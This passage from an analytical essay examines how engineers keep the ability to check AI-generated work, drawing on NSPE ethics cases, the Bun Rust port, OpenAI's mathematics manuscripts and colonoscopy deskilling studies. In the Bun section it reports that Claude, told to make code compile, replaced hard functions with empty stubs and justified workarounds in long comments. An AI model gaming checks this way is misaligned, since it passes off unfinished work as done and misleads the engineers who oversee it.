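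To check the software itself, NAFEMS recommends first trying the program on a problem with a known answer, preferably one similar to the real structure. The next steps are to estimate the important forces by hand where possible and to repeat the analysis with the model divided into smaller blocks to see whether the result changes. Collins and colleagues think that simple calculations can supply most of the important values even for a complex structure, and that engineers should always do them, both to check the computer and to understand the design. A hand calculation is thus a process control that also gives the engineer practice. If an AI tool writes the hand calculation as well, the file may look just as complete, but the engineer gets no practice and the check is no longer independent of AI.

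### The seal and the AI-assisted engineer

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer signs and seals final engineering documents. The seal indicates that the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work, which means directing it closely enough to answer for the technical decisions. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids members to sign plans on subjects in which they are not competent, or plans not prepared under their direction and control.

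The society's ethics board applied these principles to AI in Case 24-02, which involved an engineer who used AI to draft a report and to produce design documents for changes to a groundwater system. The engineer's mentor, who used to review such work, had recently retired. The engineer checked the report carefully but gave the design documents only a cursory review. The client then found that some dimensions did not line up and that the design lacked safety features required by local regulations.

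The board objected to the engineer's failure to review the design properly and stay in responsible charge of it, and to the engineer putting the client's confidential information into the AI tool without permission. It did not regard using AI as unethical in itself, and in its view engineers need not tell a client about it unless the contract requires it.

This makes an individual accountable and gives them a strong reason to check. But it assumes that a proper review would have found the missing safety features. That is reasonable for an engineer who has designed many such systems, but one who has always started from an AI draft might read every page carefully and still not know what is missing. The ban on sealing work outside one's competence covers this case in principle, but it relies on engineers to recognise the limits of their competence. The airline pilots who overrated their manual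 flying failed to do this.

Licensing offers some independent evidence of ability, because engineers usually have to pass an examination. However, most take it early in their careers, and states generally renew licences based on fees and continuing education, without re-examination. Florida considered experience when it approved reviewing firms, but experience is also an indirect measure of ability. None of these requirements regularly tests whether engineers can find the fault in a plausible design.

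The NAFEMS exercise comes closer. Engineers calculate the forces in a simplified Sleipner tricell by several methods and write down practical conclusions. A firm could turn it into a planted-fault test by giving reviewers a finished analysis with the shear understated by half. A reviewer who rejected the analysis because the forces did not balance would have demonstrated the competence that an engineer's seal is assumed to guarantee.

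## Tests, proofs and AI reviewers: controls that rely less on the engineer's judgement

An engineer who signs off a design can only catch errors they know enough to recognise, and they can also get tired or assume that a colleague has already looked. Automated tests, staged releases and proof checkers depend much less on the person who runs them, so they could catch errors in AI-generated work that nobody at a firm can follow. Two large AI projects of 2026, a rewritten program and a collection of mathematical proofs, show how far these controls work.

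### What an automated test checks

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an answer that someone wrote beforehand. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of £100 or more. One test checks that a £50 order costs £50, and another checks that a £200 order costs £180. A program that gives the discount only above £100 passes both tests, but overcharges a customer who spends exactly £100. A third test, which checks that a £100 order costs £90, catches the fault.

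People can run these tests without reading the program, but someone has to know the shop's rule and think to test the £100 case. A tester who misread the rule might expect £100 instead of £90, and a correct program would then fail the test.

Even widely used tests can be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real projects that AI companies used to compare models. Each problem has tests that check whether a solution is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of them, about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate in the whole set is probably lower, because flawed tests are one reason models fail a problem. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass did not always show that a model could solve a new problem.

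When a test fails, an engineer who can read the code can work out whether the program or the test is wrong, but one who can't might tell the AI to keep changing a correct program until it passes the faulty test.

A firm can measure how good its tests are by planting faults, as it can with human reviewers. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program with one small error in each, such as "more than £100" in place of "£100 or more", and counts how many copies fail a test. This gives a detection rate for the tests, but only for the kinds of error the tool plants.

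### A million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running and building programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many crashes and leaks. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to move 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

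The change added more than a million lines, far more than one person could review. Sumner relied on several checks:

- **The existing tests.** Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one Linux system they made about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only once every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running and that nobody had deleted any.
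- **The compiler.** Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, refuses code that breaks its rules on memory. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, which up to 64 copies of Claude fixed in parallel.
- **AI reviewers.** At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and Sumner instructed them to assume that it was wrong.
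- **Sumner himself.** He spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should translate into Rust. He then read the agents' output, compared much of the old and new code side by side, and changed the agents' instructions when he saw a recurring problem.

For example, when told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty ones, which the compiler accepts. Sumner also noticed suspiciously long comments justifying workarounds, and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The tests would probably have exposed many of the empty functions later, but an engineer with less experience might not have realised what the comments meant.

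### Faults found in the new Bun

On 15 May, the day after the merge, someone opened a public complaint that the code failed "even the most basic miri checks" (wiggels-dev, 2026). Miri is a tool that runs Rust code and looks for operations whose results the language does not define, which may cause crashes or security holes. The complaint was that code marked as safe allowed such operations. A commenter on Hacker News thought this was reasonable as a temporary state for a port from a language without Rust's protections, but strange to merge. Two days later, Sumner added regular Miri checks for part of the code and fixed a serious memory fault, according to Changelog's *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), an unofficial digest of Bun's code changes.

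Miri has limits too. According to the Rust project's documentation, it can show only whether a particular run of the code goes wrong, so a run with no reported errors does not prove the code sound.

By July the team knew of 19 regressions, faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, an `assert` statement in Zig both checked a value and added a file to a list. The Rust equivalent is removed from the version that users receive, so the program added the file on developers' machines but not in that version.

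Spotting another fault did not require such detailed knowledge of Rust. Claude had set a storage limit to 64, where the original used 2,048, and had noted in a comment that the number was a placeholder. The tests and AI reviewers let it through, and real projects ran into the limit. A person who read the comment could have asked whether anyone had put in the real number.

The first stable Rust release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, the notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed at least 13 faults as regressions in version 1.4. One made the program give up on some web requests before their time limit. The notes don't attribute these faults to the port, and version 1.4 also added many features, so some may be unrelated to it. But Sumner also counted 128 faults in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed.

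Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the tests had missed many faults in the Zig code, so there was no reason to trust them with a million lines of unreviewed Rust. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since Sumner read some of the code and AI reviewed the rest. The tests also needed to show less than Kelley implies, only that the new program behaved like the old one, which is possible even if both share some faults. But he is right that the tests could not show this for situations they did not cover, as the 19 regressions confirm.

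Bun was also an unusually favourable case, because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and Sumner, who was in charge, had written much of the old code. A firm that asks AI for a new product has no old version to compare it with, and its engineers may not understand the result as well as Sumner understood Bun.

### Releasing to a few users first

Some faults appear only in real use. In a staged release, a firm gives the new version to perhaps 1% of its users and compares crashes and complaints with those from the old version. If nothing gets worse, it extends the release to 10% and then to everyone. Otherwise it goes back to the old version, which is called a rollback.

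The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault affects a share *p* of uses, and those uses are independent, then:

**Chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* uses = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

A first stage of 1,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects one use in 10,000. With 30,000 uses, the chance is 95%.

The Rust version of Bun was similarly first available as a "canary", an early version for people willing to try it. Anthropic built it into Claude Code from 17 June, and according to Sumner "barely anyone noticed". Simon Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code contained the Rust version by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program on his own computer. The cloud company Prisma also used the new version and found that it behaved better than the old one in Prisma's own tests, but warned that the translated code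 still needed review, in pieces small enough for a person to reason about.

A staged release reveals a fault only if someone measures its effects. The shop that overcharges customers who spend exactly £100 would see no crashes, and few of those customers would complain. A rollback restores the program but doesn't undo data deletions or leaks, and a structural engineer can't reverse the collapse of a bridge.

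### What a proof checker confirms

A test covers one case at a time, whereas a proof can cover every case. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs precisely enough for a computer to check.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines an even number as one that equals 2 × *k* for some whole number *k*. The proof then has three steps:

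1. Let the two numbers be 2*a* and 2*b*.
2. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b*, which equals 2(*a* + *b*).
3. Since *a* + *b* is a whole number, the sum meets the definition of even.

Lean accepts each step of a proof only if it follows from the definitions and what came before. The person running it needs no mathematical insight to learn that the proof holds, whether a human or an AI wrote the steps.

But Lean cannot check whether the statement is the one the author meant. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies that "the numbers in the output are in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, since nothing in its output is out of order, and an AI could easily prove that it does. The engineer forgot to add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because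 anything can be proved about a number that is both above 5 and below 3.

FIGG's engineers assumed too much clamping force at a joint in the Florida footbridge. If they had written that assumption into a formal specification, a checker could have confirmed that the joint met the specification, even though the joint was no stronger.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the panel of mathematicians that advised on the release had not endorsed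 the findings.

About 42% of the main results in the 700 AI-generated mathematical works that OpenAI published have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Writing such a proof takes time even for an AI. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model needed about 88 hours to find the argument for the Navier–Stokes solution OpenAI claimed in September, and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

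OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day of publishing them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI said it had found the problems itself, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The proof checker Lean would reject a sign error like this, so OpenAI had presumably not used it to check these arguments. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some of those revisions corrected statements and hypotheses rather than proofs, and Lean cannot check whether a statement matches what its author intended.

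Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and worries mainly about those without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That would help readers judge the unchecked proofs, because an argument from a model that usually succeeds deserves more trust than one from a model that succeeds occasionally but whose answers always sound confident.

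The mathematicians were also concerned about understanding and credit. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems. If that result has a Lean proof, he can rely on it without understanding the proof, but he may be unable to explain why the result is true or extend the method to another problem. Lean also doesn't check originality. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper credit.

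Most engineering work is also harder to formalise. Mathematicians had already stated many of these problems precisely, but a customer who asks for a payment system or a footbridge leaves many requirements unstated.

### Using one AI to review another

An AI reviewer needs no formal specification, so a firm can use it on almost anything. In the Bun project, AI reviewers caught faults in code that compiled and looked plausible. In one case, the program released memory that another component was still using and would later have released again. The reviewer explained the sequence, and the fix took one line.

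Sumner's account gives no false-alarm rate and no detection rate, which would require counts of the faults the reviewers caught and missed. The reviewer had not seen the author's reasoning, which made the two copies independent in one useful way. But both came from the same model, so they may have had the same gaps in knowledge. That could explain why most of the known regressions involved code that looks identical in Zig and Rust.

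False alarms matter most when the engineer cannot judge them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are flawed, and that an AI reviewer flags 80% of the flawed changes and 10% of the sound ones. It produces 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its warnings are wrong. An engineer who is good at evaluating changes can sort through the warnings, but one who isn't can either obey them all, altering 95 sound changes, or start to ignore them.

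Lee's article describes one such warning. When she asked ChatGPT about the manuscripts, it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". Another OpenAI model had produced the proof, and without a Lean proof only a mathematician could say which model was right.

It is also unclear whether AI reviewers improve people's judgement or make them defer more. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the share of changes that received written comments from a human fell as AI reviews spread. Deference could explain this, but so could the reviewers' workload, which also doubled, and the study cannot separate the two. Skitka's students rarely missed an event when they had no automated aid, but often missed events that an aid failed to announce. If software engineers react the same way, they could be less likely to find a fault that an AI reviewer fails to flag. A firm could test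 this by giving only half of its reviewers the AI's comments and comparing how many planted faults each half finds.

### Whether engineers can let the skill go

If these controls are good enough, a firm may not need engineers who can evaluate AI-generated work. Programmers already trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce. Automated tests could also catch more flaws than engineers do. In the earlier example, a team submitted 50 flawed changes, and 10 got past the author and the reviewer. If neither of them could find any flaws, but automated tests caught 90% of the flawed changes, only five would get through.

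This argument is convincing for some skills, such as releasing memory correctly, because Rust's compiler applies its rules to every line whether or not anyone at the firm stays in practice.

The case is weaker for the five flaws that escape. The tests cannot detect them, so rerunning the tests won't help, and neither will adding reviewers who find nothing. Someone has to notice the damage, work out its cause and write a new test. Bun's developers did this after version 1.4.1, when they fixed a fault that stopped some users' programs from loading and added a test for it (notes for *Bun v1.4.2*, 2026). AI can help with all of these steps, but someone still has to recognise that the program is doing the wrong thing.

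Someone also has to write the specification. An AI can draft it, and people can usually read a specification much faster than the program it describes, which helps a team that can no longer follow the code. But if the same AI writes the program and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. A reader may also overlook a missing condition, as in the sorting example, because the conditions that are listed look right.

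To judge a specification, engineers need to know what the product must do and how it could fail, and they have usually learned much of this by building things. Nobody has tested whether they could learn it another way. A firm that plans to stop reading AI-generated code could first give its engineers specifications with one condition removed and count how many engineers notice.

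## Restoring skill after it has been lost: accountants, endoscopists and plant operators

The trials with programmers do not show how a team can regain a lost ability to evaluate AI-generated work, because they followed people who were learning something new. The pilot experiments did not retrain anyone who had measurably lost a skill. Accountants at a Finnish company, however, had to relearn work that software had done for them for years. Two studies also measured what experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, could do without AI after working with it.

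### What the accounting software did

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a company of almost 1,000 people that they call AccComp. Its services include keeping accounts for other businesses, which involves tracking their fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles. Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a business records for each year the asset is in use.

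In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation on its tax return, and the accountant has to keep track of the difference. For example, a company might record €20,000 of depreciation on a €100,000 machine in its accounts this year but only €15,000 on its tax return, a difference of €5,000. After four such years, the difference would be €20,000, and an accountant who had not followed it from the start might struggle to find out where it came from. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a longer paper on the same company, that accountants learn this work mainly by doing it because the law changes often and the official guidance is thin.

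AccComp bought a specialised program for the job. Accountants entered the price of each asset and a method of depreciation, and the program calculated the rest. It filled in a form that looked just like the tax office's own and supplied answers to questions that the tax office might ask. The company used it for seven years according to the later paper, and for more than ten according to the earlier one.

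### Why nobody noticed the loss

The program almost never made a mistake. Before AccComp had it, the tax office often queried the accountants' reports, which was annoying but helped them see when they had misunderstood something. With the program, queries became rare, and one accountant answered those that came by copying the program's text. The accountants therefore lost both practice and feedback on their work.

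AccComp had taken some precautions. The program could display the reasoning behind its calculations, and its maker offered training. The company also appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and taught colleagues what they covered. But the accountants seldom opened the explanations because they saw no practical use for them. One of them often stopped listening during internal training, since the program would apply any new rule anyway. The company encouraged but did not require the others to attend outside courses, and it did not test anyone's knowledge.

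Firms might adopt similar precautions for AI tools. A coding assistant that explains its changes gives engineers a chance to learn, but those who do not immediately need the explanation can ignore it, as the accountants did.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the program had affected two of the accountants differently. One had previously managed fixed assets by hand but had forgotten how. The other had never done it without the program, so she had no skill to lose. Both had been submitting correct reports, so a manager could not have told the two apart by their reports.

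### What happened when the software was withdrawn

In 2015 AccComp's managers decided to move all accounting to one general system, which had no functions for managing fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage them in Excel. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the company's remaining expertise.

The accountants could request features for the new system, but they did not know everything the old one did. One recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the company decided to leave out, which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences.

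After the change, nobody allocated them. The tax agency and AccComp's clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The 2023 paper reports that these questions came some months after the change, while the 2018 paper reports that the allocations had been missing for two years. Consultants from the program's maker eventually traced the differences and produced correct reports. One accountant believed that the authorities would otherwise have penalised the company.

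The error was an omission, a kind of error that participants in the automation experiments also found hard to notice. With a checklist of everything an annual report must contain, even someone who could not do the calculation would have caught it. But someone who understood the work would have had to write the list, preferably before the company switched off the old program.

### How the accountants recovered

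The accountants could still open the old program to look at past client records, and they compared its figures with their own calculations. They copied its forms into Excel and tried to work out how the program had calculated each number. They also read the tax law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and solved difficult cases together. AccComp organised workshops built around example cases and sent its accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory.

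The table sorts these steps by whether they acted on the work or on the people.

| Step | Process control or learning? |
|---|---|
| Consultants found the errors and corrected the reports | Mostly neither: they repaired work that AccComp had already delivered |
| Accountants compared new calculations with old client records | Both: a check against a known answer, and practice |
| Accountants reconstructed the program's calculations in Excel | Learning |
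| Workshops and outside courses | Learning, which a company rule made compulsory |
| Accountants wrote manuals for different kinds of case | Learning for the writers, and a guide for others that could become a control if the company required them to follow it |
| The team leader stopped giving answers until the team had tried | Learning during ordinary work |

The consultants brought the company's output back up to standard before its own accountants could have. If AccComp had kept paying them, its reports might have stayed correct without its accountants regaining their skill. An engineering firm could likewise fix a run of failures with outside help, or with a better AI model, and wrongly conclude that its staff had recovered their skills.

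By mid-2017, about two years after the change, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues saw a clear improvement in the accountants' skills. One accountant no longer had to keep consulting the instructions. But this judgement rests on interviews, and only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody gave the accountants cases to solve before and after the recovery, so the papers do not show how much skill came back. They also cannot show which step helped most, because the accountants took most of the steps at around the same time while also doing the work by hand every day.

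Some people at AccComp doubted that recovering the lost skill was worth the trouble. The accountants asked the company to automate the work again, and one was unhappy that it now took up most of her time. Their manager said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual work. Yet he also welcomed a "return to the roots", because people who had lost the know-how would not be alarmed by a wrong number. Accountants are legally responsible for these reports, so there is a strong reason for them to be able to check the figures. That does not mean they should do every calculation by hand, and AccComp later tried to automate the repetitive parts again.

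### Polish endoscopists on the days without AI

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can develop into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which he or she finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

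In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a system at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which doctors used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before it arrived with those without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change so that the doctors could get used to the system.

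The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for an average of almost 28 years. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After they had started using it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

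Other measures did not show a clear decline. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could have been due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are uncommon, so a study of this size could easily miss a change in how many were found.

If the AI caused the fall, the Polish result is discouraging for firms that hope to preserve skill by having staff work without AI part of the time. After the change, these doctors still did almost half of their eligible examinations without AI (648, compared with 734 with it), but their unaided performance dropped.

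### Other explanations for the Polish result

The centres assigned days with and without AI only after the system had arrived, so the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. Other changes between the periods could have affected the detection rate. For example, patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, so the age difference would tend to lower the detection rate and the sex difference would tend to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline.

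In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. She also objects that Budzyń and colleagues did not report withdrawal times (how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back), which matter because doctors who hurry see less, with or without AI.

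The doctors in the study did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The two periods were about equally long, so the rate rose by roughly 74%. If that increase reflects the doctors' whole workload, they may have had less time for each patient. The study of code reviewers by He and colleagues also could not separate the effects of workload from those of the tool.

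Each doctor did about 42 of the examinations before the change and 34 after it, too few to measure any one person's decline reliably. The Hospitalist reports that detection without AI fell at all four centres, but by amounts that varied widely. A fall at every centre makes it less likely that one unusual centre produced the result, although a shared cause such as a heavier workload could still explain it.

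Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have changed a habit rather than lost a skill, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Zhou describes an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. Doctors who had grown used to waiting for the markers might have continued to look around less on days without them. If so, a reminder or a period without AI might be enough to restore the old habit, whereas an accountant who no longer knows that a calculation exists needs more than a reminder.

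In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish finding as a signal for further research because it comes from a single before-and-after study. That seems fair. Budzyń and colleagues are also cautious, concluding only that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

The finding could also affect how researchers measure the benefits of AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors detect adenomas in 28% of patients before they have ever used AI, in 30% with AI, and in 22% without it once they are used to having it. A trial that compared the last two figures would attribute a gain of eight percentage points to the AI, although detection was only two points higher than before doctors started using it. Zhou notes that researchers would have to examine the design of each earlier trial to know whether this had happened.

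### Norwegian endoscopists after the AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers analysed 5,013 examinations and counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 mm or larger.

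| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but made no detectable difference to the experienced ones. Neither group's performance after the AI was removed differed significantly from its performance before.

The inexperienced group's detection rate appears to have ended close to where it started, once differences between doctors are taken into account. The raw figures show the group keeping more than half of its gain, which would suggest that working with AI had taught the doctors something, but the mix of doctors changed. Three of the seven did very few examinations in the last phase (14, 17 and 25), and two of those three had low detection rates from the beginning. The doctors who remained busy were mostly the ones who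 found more polyps. Weighting each doctor's last-phase result by the number of examinations he or she did in the first phase gives a final group rate of about 30%, slightly below the starting rate. The researchers' statistical model, which accounts for differences between doctors, also showed almost no change.

Averages can hide changes in individuals. Pedersen and colleagues classify six of the 13 doctors as worse in the last phase than in the first, five as better and two as unchanged. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second doctor did only 47 examinations in the last phase. Chance could account for much of this variation, so a firm that wants to know whether a particular engineer has lost a skill would need to test that person on many cases.

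### Whether the two colonoscopy studies disagree

The studies differed in what they counted, when they tested the doctors and how large a change they could have detected.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What the doctor had to find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, as judged by eye |
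| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, assigned at random, while still using AI on others | After they had stopped using AI |
| Odds of finding something, after AI compared with before | 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

In the last row, a figure below 1 means the doctors found less afterwards. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors excludes 0.69, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely for the polyps that Pedersen and colleagues counted. But the intervals overlap, and a moderate loss would be compatible with both studies. If the two figures for experienced doctors measured the same thing, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 7% of the time.

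However, they measured slightly different things. Sánchez describes a trial in which the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were mainly small. If doctors come to rely on AI mostly for small growths, they may become worse at finding them without it. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed such a decline. But larger polyps are more likely to be dangerous, so the Norwegian result is reassuring on the point that matters more to patients.

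The study also had limited statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Pedersen and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, with 688 examinations in each phase for each group. By the standard formula, that number gives a chance of only about 50% for each group alone, and 80% for both groups combined. The experienced doctors did more examinations than planned, and the inexperienced ones did fewer in the last phase. A fall of five points would therefore have had roughly a 75% chance of being detected among the experienced doctors and a 45% chance among the inexperienced ones. The study gives fairly good evidence that experienced doctors suffered no large, lasting loss, but weak evidence about inexperienced doctors.

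Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference between the two results. Doctors might do worse without AI while they are still using it on other days, then recover once they stop using it. If so, ordinary work without AI can restore the skill, at least in people who had the skill before and used AI for only a few months.

But the Norwegian study did not test the doctors without AI during the months when they were using it, so they may not have lost any skill to recover. The average for the last phase also does not show how they did in the first week after losing the AI, because their examinations in that phase were spread over months. To observe a recovery, researchers would have to test the same doctors without AI at three points: before it is introduced, while they are using it on other days, and at intervals after it is removed. The Polish study covered the first two points,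 and the Norwegian study covered the first and last.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, also found no decline. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection rates without AI held steady for three years after AI was introduced, and doctors who already had high rates improved faster. A commentary titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI, and they accept that this objection applies to their own study too.

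All three studies concern noticing something on a screen, which is only one of the skills an engineer needs. A reviewer who has found a suspicious line of code must still work out whether it is wrong. None of these doctors had to decide without help whether the AI's reasoning was sound, so the detection rates cannot be used to estimate how engineers would perform. The study designs would be easier to apply to engineers. A software firm could count how many planted faults its engineers find before they adopt an AI tool, while they are using it, and after some weeks without it.

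### How quickly unused skills fade

In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 studies of people who had learned a task and then stopped practising it. People lost almost no skill within a day, but after more than a year their performance had dropped by an average of 1.4 standard deviations, so a typical person did worse than about 92% of people had at the end of training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks judged by accuracy than on those judged by speed.

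Evaluating a design is a mental task in which accuracy matters most, so engineers have reason to expect to lose considerable skill if they stop doing it altogether. But most engineers who work with AI still read some code and fix some faults, so they may lose skill more slowly than someone with no practice. The average also combines very different tasks, so a firm cannot use it to calculate when a structural engineer will need a refresher.

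Skill loss can be uneven. AccComp's accountants lost the ability to do the work that the program had taken over, and had no occasion to find out. They still did other accounting every day and did not become worse accountants in general. An engineer might similarly remain good at explaining requirements to an AI tool while losing the ability to trace a failure through several parts of a program.

### Refreshers for procedures that people seldom use

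Process plant operators have long had this problem with procedures they rarely need, such as restarting a plant after a shutdown. Airlines use recurrent simulator sessions to prepare pilots for rare emergencies. In 2014, Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank used a simulated process-control plant to compare four kinds of refresher training, including practising the task again and mentally rehearsing its steps.

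Their approach would suit an experiment with engineers, because refreshers differ in the resources they need. Practising on a realistic system takes equipment and hours of work, whereas an engineer can rehearse a procedure mentally at a desk. A firm could first teach all its engineers to trace a certain kind of failure by hand. A few weeks later, one group would trace a new failure, a second would talk through how they would trace it, and a third would have no refresher. After several months, everyone would face an unfamiliar failure without AI. If talking through the procedure worked nearly as well as carrying it out, the firm could schedule refreshers more often.

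Such an experiment would test how to maintain a recently learned skill, not how to rebuild one after years of relying on automation, as the accountants had to. To study rebuilding, researchers would need to start with people who had demonstrably lost the skill, then assign some to retraining and others to ordinary work without the tool. The comparison group matters because ordinary work may restore a good deal of the skill by itself, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest it did for the Polish doctors' Norwegian counterparts.

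A refresher should also train the ability that the firm wants to restore. Repeating a familiar procedure may help people remember its steps, but the pilots in Landman and colleagues' experiment coped better with a new combination of failures after unpredictable practice.

### Why relearning is faster than learning

People who have forgotten something often relearn it faster than they learned it the first time. Psychologists call the difference savings:

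**Savings = (time to learn at first − time to relearn) ÷ time to learn at first**

In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory by learning and relearning lists of meaningless syllables. Relearning a list took about a third less time than learning it had if he waited a day, and about a fifth less if he waited a month. Some memory of the list remained even when he could no longer recite it.

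Suppose an engineer once needed 40 hours of practice to become good at tracing failures in a payment system. After some years of leaving this to AI, she does badly on a test but gets back to her old standard after ten hours of practice, a savings of 75%. A junior colleague who has only ever used AI gets the same low score, but he may need the full 40 hours because he has no earlier learning to draw on. He also needs instruction, since practice alone will not remind him of principles he never knew.

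These hours are invented, and learning syllables is a poor model of engineering judgement, which depends on understanding how parts of a system affect one another. The savings for such skills would have to be measured. But the example shows why one test cannot tell a firm whether an engineer has lost a skill or never acquired it. The firm would have to give both people some practice and see how quickly they improve.

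AccComp had one accountant who had previously managed fixed assets by hand and one who never had, and both had to do so after 2015. If the company had recorded how long each took to solve the same cases, it would have had a small comparison of relearning with first learning, but neither paper reports one. The accountant who was new to the manual work did have general training in accounting, which probably helped her, just as knowing how to program helps a junior engineer learn to trace failures.

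Savings also shrink when the work has changed. Tax rules changed while AccComp's program was applying them automatically, so even the accountant who had once known the work had to learn some of it for the first time. An engineer who returns to manual debugging after five years may find that the firm has adopted new languages and services. Knowing how to narrow down the cause of a failure would still be useful, but familiarity with the old system might not be.

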